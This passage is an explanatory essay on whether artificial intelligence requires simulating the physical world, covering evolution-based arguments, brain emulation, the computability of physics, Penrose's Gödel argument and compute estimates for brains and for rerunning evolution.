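# Does artificial intelligence require simulating the physical world?

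## The claim and the different things it can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do work that takes intelligence when people do it. Part of the field has long aimed for human-level AI, a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Engineers have tried many ways to build one. One family of proposals would recreate the process that produced human intelligence, which was physics acting on one planet for about four billion years. If a computer could run that process again, intelligence should emerge, whether or not anyone understood how it worked.

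Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Human intelligence arose by physical processes.
2. A computer can simulate physical processes.
3. A good enough simulation of the processes that gave rise to intelligence would give rise to it again.
4. So a good enough simulation would yield intelligence.

A simulation is a computation that steps a model of a physical system forward in time at a chosen level of detail. To forecast the weather, for example, a computer stores the temperature, pressure and wind at points on a grid, uses equations to calculate their values a few minutes later, and repeats.

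Both premises have doubters. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defended a closely related argument, whose first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". The philosopher noted that people who think evolution had supernatural help or needed an extraordinary amount of luck will reject this premise. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) support the second premise, at least for brains, by appealing to the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that an idealised computer can compute anything that a physical system can. They add that the thesis, even if true, would not make the computation feasible.

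The third premise raises two separate worries. One comes from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that a machine could copy human behaviour perfectly and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, and defining human-level AI by the work a system can do has the same effect. The other worry, which seems more serious, is whether a second run would go the same way.

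The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would stay the same if someone replayed the tape of life. Vidal (2008), in *The Future of Scientific Simulations*, points out that a perfect tape on a perfect player would give exactly the same result, but that small fluctuations in a chaotic system could lead to a quite different one. So the third premise is safe for an exact copy of Earth's history, which nobody has the data to make, but much less safe for a rerun that merely resembles that history.

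### One way, or the only way

Suppose that all three premises are true. They then support the sufficiency claim, that simulating the right part of physical reality would produce intelligence. They do not support the necessity claim, that intelligence cannot be produced without such a simulation. For that, the argument needs one more premise:

5. No shorter route to intelligence exists.

The first four lines give no reason to believe the fifth. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, make this point about genetic algorithms, which are programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. Human evolution implies that running such algorithms is one way to produce intelligence, but it does not imply that this is the only way or the easiest.

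The extra premise is also much harder to establish than the others. One working case is enough to prove the sufficiency claim, but proving the necessity claim requires showing that no program anyone could ever write would be intelligent without simulating the physical world. The algorithm view is a bet that such a program exists, in the form of a learning or reasoning procedure yet to be found.

The two claims also set different limits on how hard AI is. If simulating the physical world is sufficient for intelligence, the easiest route to intelligence is at most as hard as the simulation, whereas if it is necessary, every route is at least that hard. Similarly, a nine-hour road to a town shows that the town is at most nine hours away, but the trip must take at least nine hours only if there is no shorter road. Confusing the two claims can lead someone to treat the difficulty of the simulation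 as proof that AI is far off, when the sufficiency claim shows only that AI is no harder than the simulation.

Flight is the standard illustration. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), an early example by the roboticist Hans Moravec, argues that animal intelligence shows thinking machines are possible, just as birds, bats and insects show that heavier-than-air flight is possible. Moravec expected engineers to be able to match evolution because evolution had to work in stages, from molecules to cells to organs. Designing something all at once takes effort that grows exponentially with the number of its parts, but building small assemblies first and then combining them takes effort that grows roughly in line with the number of stages. An evolved thing therefore cannot be impossibly hard to design.

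People built aeroplanes without first simulating a bird. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* reports that before the Wright brothers, people did not understand how birds soared without flapping or how they stayed stable in the air, and that a full theory of flapping flight is still missing. Aeroplanes arrived anyway, at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. An observer in the 1890s who insisted that a flying machine needed feathers and flapping would have overestimated what flight required.

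This is one case, and the essay calls it weak evidence about AI. But it does show that a property of brains or evolution can look important without being necessary, as flapping did for flight. Anyone who claims such a property is necessary has to show that the goal cannot be reached without it.

The writer Gwern Branwen remarked in 2022 that simulating everything molecule by molecule gives only a vacuous upper bound on what AI would require. The bound is valid, but it is so high that it rules out almost none of the answers people have proposed.

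### Simulation, emulation and how to count the cost

The ceiling depends on how detailed the simulation must be. An emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce what the original system does, not only its average behaviour. A climate model that reproduces average July rainfall simulates the atmosphere in the ordinary sense. To emulate the atmosphere, it would have to produce storms that form, move and break up as real ones do.

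Sandberg and Bostrom give a stricter version. Take a system with a state x(t), which changes step by step under a rule f and the inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance, even if its internal rule is different. It emulates the other if its internal rule is also the same, though its states may be labelled differently.

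Taken literally, the definition is hard to meet if the brain is chaotic, because nearly identical starting states in a chaotic system soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. They therefore require only that the model's error be smaller than the noise already in the brain. An emulated person would then do something the original might well have done, though not exactly what the original does.

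The designer of a simulation must still decide which properties are relevant. A program that emulates an old games console reproduces its processor and memory but not the electrons in its circuits, because the games do not depend on them. Nobody yet knows which properties of a brain a simulation would have to reproduce.

Simulating a neuron in more detail takes more computation, which researchers measure in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures how fast a computer works. By the figures that Shulman and Bostrom use, a very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a model that is realistic about the cell's electrical behaviour takes 1,200,000, which is about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

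### Four things that one might simulate

People who talk of "simulating the universe" to get AI can have very different objects in mind.

The most literal reading is that AI requires simulating the cosmos from its beginning. Vidal, a philosopher then at the Free University of Brussels, proposed such a simulation in 2008, linking physical evolution to biological and then cultural evolution. He wanted to let cosmologists, who have only one universe to study and cannot rerun it, replay it with the same laws or with others. He cites a simpler earlier example by the physicist Victor Stenger, who generated 100 model universes by varying four physical constants at random. Vidal did not propose his simulation as a way to create AI, and in his scheme an intelligent civilisation builds it, although a simulation that included culture would have to contain some intelligence.

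The main difficulty, as Vidal also sees, is that a complete simulation of the universe would be as complex as the universe itself and could not run faster. A simulation has to be simpler than what it models to be of practical use, so anyone who wants to get AI from a simulated cosmos has to leave things out. Most of the cosmos, including its distant galaxies, is an obvious candidate for omission.

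The remaining possibility is simulating the Earth with its life, which is what the evolutionary argument for AI is usually about. Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of that argument. In the first, blind evolution produced intelligence, so the problem cannot be terribly hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. This version involves no simulation, and a believer in the algorithm view can accept all of it. In the second, which depends on simulation, computers will become fast enough to run genetic algorithms with as much selecting power as natural selection had, and these will produce comparable results.

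Even this second version does not require simulating the whole Earth. Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to evolve the chemistry by which cells get their energy. The dispute is over how much of the surroundings to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a sceptic who insists that general intelligence will evolve only in a world much like the one our ancestors lived in. Simulating that world would take a lot of computing on top of what the creatures' brains need. They reply that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would plausibly do better than a copy of nature. That is a reasonable guess, but they offer no experiment to support it.

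A third thing to simulate is a single brain. Whole brain emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it, means scanning a particular brain in detail and building software that behaves in essentially the same way. It copies a brain that has already evolved, so it doesn't require simulating evolution. The builders wouldn't need a theory of intelligence either, only a database of the brain's parts and connections and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Chalmers bases a separate argument on emulation: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and an emulated brain would be AI.

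The cosmos contains the Earth, and the Earth contains brains. If simulating one brain is enough for artificial intelligence, then simulating the Earth or the cosmos at the same level of detail is also enough. But if artificial intelligence requires simulating the whole cosmos, it also requires simulating the brains in it. The sufficiency claim is therefore easiest to defend for the cosmos, and the necessity claim is easiest to defend for a single brain. It is easy to argue for sufficiency with the cosmos in mind and then mistakenly assert necessity.

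The last object, a world model, is of a different kind. It is an internal model, usually learned from data, that predicts approximately how an environment responds to actions. A driver who slows down because a ball has rolled into the road is relying on something like it. A world model counts as a simulation because it steps part of the world forward in time, but it is very coarse, and the system builds it by learning. The claim that AI must "simulate the world" in this sense is compatible with the algorithm view, since a learning algorithm could produce the model.

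### Who holds that simulation is needed

The claim that AI requires simulating the cosmos or the Earth is mostly an informal position. People make it in conversation, and in print it appears as the view of an imagined opponent whom the author wants to answer. Shulman and Bostrom describe one such sceptic. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes another, who finds it plausible that engineers will have to produce intelligence "the way evolution did it", over many generations of large populations.

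Chalmers once came fairly close to this claim. The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, reported him as saying that direct human methods would not take machines beyond human intelligence, and that simulated evolution was the most plausible way. That is weaker than saying it is the only way. His paper is more open, listing brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as routes to AI, and he thinks only direct programming is unlikely to succeed.

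Simulating evolution is not the only way to build AI without understanding intelligence. Brain emulation does not require that understanding, and neither does machine learning, in which engineers write a learning procedure that finds a solution they may be unable to explain. The informal view still has a reasonable motive. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield counts three approaches to human-equivalent AI: design it, reverse-engineer it or evolve it. He writes that evolution attracts people because it avoids the problem of understanding how intelligence works. To someone who thinks humans will never understand intelligence, rerunning evolution may seem the only option left.

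The clearest published claim that AI requires simulation concerns simulating a single brain, and its defenders use it to argue that human-level AI is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) hold that "the only way" to engineer human-level AI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nerves in their cognitive role) in software. They argue that an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior, and that no such model is possible for a complex system such as this one. A self-published paper by Atilgan makes a similar but looser claim, that general intelligence requires physical integration with biological neural architecture or a faithful replica of it.

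In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport disputes the "only way" premise. He argues that emulating the brain may be one way to reach the goal, but it is not the goal itself, and there may be other ways. He also doubts that the copy would have to be so exact. People hold conversations without predicting one another perfectly, and a self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not none. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith do say that they have considered and rejected the alternatives to emulation, but their conclusion requires showing that no other alternatives exist, and rejecting the ones proposed so far does not show that.

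Chalmers disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith about whether anyone can emulate a brain, but this is only part of the dispute. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, Chalmers loses his emulation argument for AI but keeps his evolutionary one. To conclude that AI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that emulation is the only way to build it. Without that premise, their mathematics would rule out copying brains but not other methods.

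## Whether physics can be computed, and how much of it a mind needs

The argument's second premise, that a computer can simulate physical processes, grew out of a conjecture about calculation. In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that one simple kind of machine could compute anything people would naturally regard as computable. Turing's version, the Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. An ordinary computer is in effect a Turing machine with a limited tape.

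In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch turned the conjecture into a claim about the physical world. His principle is that a single universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. By "finite means" he meant that only a finite part of the machine changes at each step, and that a finite rule determines how it changes. By "perfectly" he meant that someone who prepared the computer and the real system in matching ways, then ran the same experiments on both, would get results with the same probabilities.

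### What Deutsch's principle leaves open

In a world that obeyed classical physics, a digital computer would fail this test. The angle of a classical pendulum can take any value in a continuous range, but a computer can store only finitely many digits. It therefore cannot represent most of the pendulum's states exactly, though it can approximate them as closely as the programmer likes.

Deutsch showed that quantum theory removes this obstacle for systems with a finite number of distinguishable states. He described a quantum version of Turing's machine and proved that it can carry out any quantum process on a finite memory to any desired accuracy. He then argued that it can simulate real systems of this kind perfectly. Real systems are never completely isolated from their surroundings, because isolating one would require cooling part of it to absolute zero, which the third law of thermodynamics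 forbids. Their behaviour is therefore always a little noisy, and the machine can match noisy behaviour exactly by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, among processes it can already carry out.

Whether everything in nature has finitely many states is a further question, and Deutsch left it open. He did cite some favourable evidence from the theory of black holes, which implies that a region enclosed by a surface of area A has at most

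N(A) = exp(Ac³/4ħG)

distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The number is enormous but finite. *Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) defends the opposite view, that space and time cannot come in discrete grains, that the universe is therefore analog, and that nobody can write a program to simulate it. But if the goal is intelligence, continuity seems a weak objection. Brains are warm and noisy, and the thousandth decimal place of a voltage is far below the noise. A brain that depended on it could not work reliably.

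The principle also sets no limit on how long a simulation takes, so a simulation that is possible in Deutsch's sense can still be infeasible in practice. His quantum machine can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, but it can do some tasks faster. An ordinary computer that tracks a quantum system exactly has to store a list of numbers that doubles in length with each two-state particle added. For 300 such particles, the list has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

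Simulating a particular object also requires knowing its initial state, so that the computer can be put into the matching state. Deutsch points out that an experimenter can prepare a quantum system in any permitted state but cannot, in general, measure what state a system is already in. So no instrument could read the complete state of a living brain, let alone that of the Earth four billion years ago. Anyone who wants to rerun evolution has to start from a plausible state instead.

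Finally, the principle could be false. Deutsch compared it to the conservation of energy, a general claim that is true only if the correct detailed theories of physics obey it. He saw nothing contradictory in a physical device that computes something no Turing machine can, and he thought that experiments could give evidence for one. Everything known when he wrote seemed to fit the principle, and in a 2012 essay he concluded from it that AI must be possible.

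### Penrose and the mathematician who sees too much

The Royal Society published Deutsch's paper after the physicist Roger Penrose submitted it on Deutsch's behalf. Penrose later became the best-known opponent of the idea that a computer could do everything a brain does. His argument builds on a 1961 paper by the philosopher John Lucas and starts from two theorems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and that it cannot prove its own consistency.

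The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that a computer program captures all of a human mathematician's reasoning. The program is then equivalent to some formal system F.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove that F is consistent.
4. So the mathematician knows something that F cannot prove, and the program does not capture all of the mathematician's reasoning after all.

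If this works for every F, then human understanding is not a computation, and no computer can simulate whatever the brain does when it understands.

The second step is the weak one. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises the argument as saying that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems. They can, but the argument needs them to do it for the system that describes their own reasoning. That system would presumably be as complicated as a brain, and nobody has seen it. Mathematicians also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he had built arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

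*Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), a letter sympathetic to Penrose, says critics and defenders agree that either human mathematical thought is inconsistent or part of it is not algorithmic. This leaves out a third possibility, that a mathematician is a consistent computational system that cannot establish its own consistency, as Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect. Such a mathematician could still prove that *if* F is consistent, then Gödel's unprovable statement is true, but F can prove that too.

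Penrose also needed a place in the brain where the non-computable process could happen. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. They suggested that gravity makes quantum states there collapse in a way that no computer could calculate. Critics objected that such states would decay far too quickly in warm tissue. Faizal and colleagues reply that later work has answered the early objections and that quantum biology has since produced supporting evidence, including studies of how microtubules absorb and emit light.

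I doubt that this evidence could settle much even if it held up.

Deutsch's universal quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can. Quantum effects in neurons would mean that simulating a brain on ordinary hardware takes more computation, but they would not make the brain non-computable. Penrose needs new physics beyond current quantum theory to argue that it is.

His argument also doesn't support the view that AI requires simulating the world. If he is right, no program would have understanding, including a digital simulation of a brain, so the sufficiency claim and the algorithm view would both be false.

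### Undecidability and the Game of Life

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the universe. They imagine a finished theory of quantum gravity, written as a formal system with finitely many axioms, and assume that it is consistent and can express arithmetic. Gödel's theorem then implies that the theory cannot prove some true statements, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that it cannot define truth for its own sentences. They infer that some physical facts, perhaps including the detailed microscopic states of particular black holes, cannot be derived by any algorithm. Because a simulation is an algorithm and would leave those facts out, they conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation.

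They also use a result of Gregory Chaitin's, but overstate it by taking it to mean that a formal system can neither prove nor refute any statement above a certain complexity. If A is an enormously complicated sentence, so is "A or not A", which is trivial to prove. Chaitin's theorem applies only to statements asserting that a particular string of symbols is very complex.

The main problem, though, is the step from what a theory can prove to what a computer can run. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as an independent project, illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every tick, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. With a suitable starting pattern, these rules can carry out any computation, so no general method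 can decide whether a pattern will ever settle down. A cheap laptop can still run the game, because it only has to count neighbours to compute the next tick, and doesn't have to predict the pattern's long-term behaviour. A commenter in a forum thread, *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025), made the same objection without any formal apparatus, saying that the argument would show that nobody can simulate the Game of Life, which people do all the time.

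Turing's halting problem, the standard example of an undecidable question, works the same way. It asks whether a given program will ever stop. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) explains that if the program stops, running it will eventually show this, but if it never stops, no finite run can show that. Each step of the run is easy to compute, but the undecidable question covers an unlimited number of steps.

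Undecidability would therefore block simulation only if computing nature's next state required answering an undecidable question. Faizal and colleagues suggest a possible case, in which gravity makes quantum states collapse by a process that no algorithm can reproduce. This would be a counterexample to Deutsch's principle, but they report no experiment that supports it. In their 2026 letter, they respond to a different complaint, that they had made physics depend on human minds. They say that the non-algorithmic truths belong to nature, whether or not anybody grasps them. Redden's objection applies equally to that version.

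### What an exact copy would cost

Suppose that physics is computable. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how much computing the universe could have done so far. He used a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, by which a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second. Multiplying the energy of the matter within the observable universe by the universe's age, and ignoring small factors, he got

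operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

where ρ is the density of the universe, about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, and t is its age, about 10¹⁰ years. The matter could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits of information, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. For comparison, Lloyd's generous estimate for all the computers people had ever built was around 10³¹ operations.

A computer made of all the matter in the universe could have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations, and a quantum computer would need at least that many to simulate the whole of cosmic history accurately. An exact simulation of the universe therefore needs a computer with the resources of the universe, which quantifies Vidal's point that the complete simulation would be as complex as the original.

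In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) did a similar calculation for energy to test the hypothesis that people already live in a simulation. He estimated the maximum information a region could contain and multiplied it by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. For the visible universe, down to the smallest length that has meaning in current physics, he got 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits. Just storing them would take about 10³⁰ times more energy than the universe contains. The Earth alone, at the same resolution, would take as much energy as converting all the mass of a cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, and the simulator would need roughly that much again at every time step.

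Vazza's third case is an Earth simulated at the coarsest resolution that would not conflict with existing observations. He put this at about 10⁻²¹ centimetres, because detectors at the South Pole have recorded neutrinos energetic enough to probe that scale after crossing the planet. Starting this simulation would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest that physics seems to allow, would need at least ten million years to simulate one second.

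Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on this paper in the same journal and set out their objection in an essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original hypothesis never required simulating everything. It allowed the simulator to leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in small details only when somebody looked. Vazza had argued that keeping many observers' experiences consistent would soon become as demanding as simulating the planet. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it.

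Whoever is right, someone building AI has an easier task than either side assumes, because they do not have to fool physicists inside the simulation. The resolution they need therefore does not depend on what neutrino detectors at the South Pole can measure. Vazza notes that 10⁻²¹ centimetres, about a ten-trillionth of the width of an atom, seems safely smaller than anything relevant to biology.

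The time step matters even more. The ten million years come from a step of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, again chosen for the neutrinos. When Vazza tried a step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, the black hole took between 40 and 10,000 seconds to simulate one second. Chemists who simulate proteins commonly use steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, and by the same arithmetic, a step that long would let the black hole simulate the Earth faster than real time. The computer is still a fantasy, but simulating chemistry instead of particle physics reduces the computation required by about sixteen orders of magnitude.

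### One history or a typical one

Even a coarse simulation faces two obstacles that people sometimes take to be fatal. One is chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows roughly exponentially:

error(t) ≈ error(0) × e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast nearby histories separate. Better measurements help surprisingly little. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, then instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings eat up the whole improvement. No achievable precision would let anyone start from the early Earth and predict that *Homo sapiens* would appear.

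The other obstacle is computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Some systems have a shortcut. An astronomer, for example, can calculate where a planet will be in a century without working through every day in between. A system is irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all of them. The Game of Life seems to be irreducible for many starting patterns. *Computation All the Way Down* (Wolfram, 2020) describes science as moving from explaining things with equations to explaining them with programs. Irreducibility is part of why this change matters, because a scientist can sometimes use an equation to skip ahead but may have to run a program through every step.

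A computer can produce a history of the same kind as the real one, even though chaos prevents anyone from predicting the real one and irreducibility rules out shortcuts for computing it. Climate models, for example, cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon in 2060, but they produce plausible rain and storms typical of the real atmosphere.

Cosmologists do the same for galaxies. Vazza mentions the Illustris simulation, which generated about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of raw data. His earlier work suggests that about 10¹⁷ bits are enough to describe statistically how the largest structures in the universe evolved. An exact description needs more than 10¹²⁴ bits.

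The argument for AI by simulation requires only a typical history, which need not match our own. Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation requires only the right probabilities, so two perfect simulations of the same noisy system can turn out differently. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) lists constraints that would stop anyone from building a simulation identical to the universe and using it to foretell the future, but those constraints don't rule out non-identical simulations. A typical history of an Earth-like planet might still contain no intelligence, but the simulation would then fail through bad luck, not because physics can't be computed.

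Irreducibility doesn't imply the necessity claim, though it can tempt people towards it. Even if evolution has no shortcut, there may be a shortcut to what it produced. A slow, haphazard program might sort a list of names by swapping pairs. Finding out exactly how the list looks after the thousandth swap may require running the program that far, but a better program can sort the list without reproducing those swaps. Irreducibility concerns the exact path of one process, and other processes might also produce intelligence.

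### How much detail a brain needs

If a typical history is enough, a simulation can leave out any detail that doesn't affect the kind of thing it produces. The brain is the best case for working out how much can be left out, because researchers have tried to estimate it.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation lists eleven levels of detail. The coarsest treats the brain as a set of functional modules, and the finest models its quantum mechanics. The table gives their estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at some of the levels in between. The last column shows each estimate multiplied by 10⁹ seconds, or a little over thirty years.

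| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | FLOP for thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | when each neuron fires, and how strongly it affects others | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Electrophysiology | voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 10³¹ |
| Metabolome | also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10³⁴ |
| Proteome | also proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
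| Single molecules | the random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 10⁵² |

The estimated computing power needed to emulate a brain varies by twenty-five orders of magnitude, depending on the level of detail simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for scale separation, a level at which the finer details average out. A gas has such a level, so engineers can design an engine using pressure and temperature without following any molecule. Nobody has shown that the brain has one, or where it would be. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at a workshop, most expected emulation to need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, though a couple thought it might require the states of individual protein complexes.

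In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, whether or not that software resembled a brain. His main method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections at which one neuron influences another. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on between about one signal every ten seconds and one every second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If handling each signal takes between 1 and 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

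Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The upper figure draws on the same physics that Vazza applied to planets. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting this to a limit on FLOP/s requires further assumptions about how the brain computes, but the erasure limit makes the very high estimates hard to believe.

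Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 10⁹ seconds gives 10²⁴ FLOP, a rough figure for the computing a brain does by age thirty. With Carlsmith's full range, the total could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶. This is roughly the computing needed to run software as efficient as the brain for as long as a person takes to grow up and learn a profession. An emulation would need at least a thousand times more, by the estimates in the table, because it has to reproduce how the brain works. Nobody yet knows how to write software as efficient as the brain, and Carlsmith's estimate does not include the computing needed to find it.

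These numbers also show that little of the physics in a brain is likely to matter for thinking. *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015) cites Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter, about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on 10³¹ bits. A brain weighs slightly more than a kilogram, but if Carlsmith is roughly right, it needs about thirty-five orders of magnitude fewer operations a second. The gap is this large because nearly all the energy in Lloyd's limit is locked up in the mass of atomic nuclei, which is there whether or not the brain is thinking.

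### What emulation has achieved

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring work in neuroscience, hardware and software. They note that the field is so small that a single researcher's arrival or departure can change its direction.

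Its best results so far come from the fruit fly. In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published a map of the neurons in an adult fly's brain and the connections between them. Philip Shiu, one of the report's co-authors, and his colleagues used this map to build a working model, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). The model has more than 125,000 simulated neurons and about 50 million connections. Each neuron follows the same simple rule. It adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The map supplied the number of connections between neurons and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits the others.

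When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network and reached the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed several of its predictions. It also gave a good account of a circuit for grooming the antennae. The simulated neurons were crude and left out nearly all of the cell's chemistry, so these results are some evidence for scale separation.

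But it falls well short of an emulation. The simulated neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas many real ones fire all the time. The model leaves out the direct electrical connections between cells, and the hormones and other chemicals that change how circuits behave when a fly is hungry or tired. Its connections don't change with experience, so it cannot learn. It reproduces only some of the paths by which a sensation leads to a movement.

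A wiring map leaves many such gaps. It shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't directly give the strength of each connection or how quickly each cell responds. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but the map alone has not been enough to predict what the worm will do. Lappalainen and colleagues tried another way of filling the gaps in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They matched a model's wiring to part of the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown quantities, as engineers train an artificial neural network, until the model could detect motion. The simulated neurons responded much as real ones do in experiments, so in this case training recovered part of what the scan was missing.

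In 2025 a group of laboratories called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

If emulating one brain is enough for AI, only about 1.5 kilograms of tissue would have to be simulated instead of a universe. Simulating thirty years of that brain at the level of spiking neurons would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with Lloyd's estimate of 10¹²⁰ operations for the history of the universe. Most of the reduction comes from leaving out the rest of the universe and nearly all of the physics inside the brain. Some comes from copying a brain that has already evolved, which avoids repeating a search that took hundreds of millions of years. A builder with neither a brain scan nor a theory of intelligence would have to repeat that search.

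## How much computing it would take to run evolution again

Running evolution again would take enough computing to simulate every creature that evolved along the way, as well as the brain that eventually resulted. Several people have estimated the total, with results from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ mostly because they disagree about how much of the planet has to be simulated along with the brains.

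### Counting the brains

The best-known figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, tried to work out when people could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, describes her approach as treating computing power as the key bottleneck. Cotra took six biological quantities, which she called anchors, as guides to how much computing the training might need. One of them is the evolution anchor, the computing done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. She got it by multiplying three numbers:

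10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra counted time from the first nervous systems, about 600 million years ago. That is nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. Her estimate includes no computation for the roughly three billion years of life before that.

The animals are nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time, and Cotra took the middle of that range. She assumed each worm's nervous system does the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP/s. For *C. elegans*, a nematode with 302 neurons, this comes to about 30 FLOP/s per neuron.

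Cotra let worms stand for the whole animal kingdom and checked this choice against the other extreme, humans. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵. For most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none, while the number of tiny animals was probably about the same as now.

By this count, running one second of evolution takes 10²⁵ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review by Ahuja and Schmidt from a 2023 mentorship programme, compares this with the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year. That training took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to run about two seconds of evolution.

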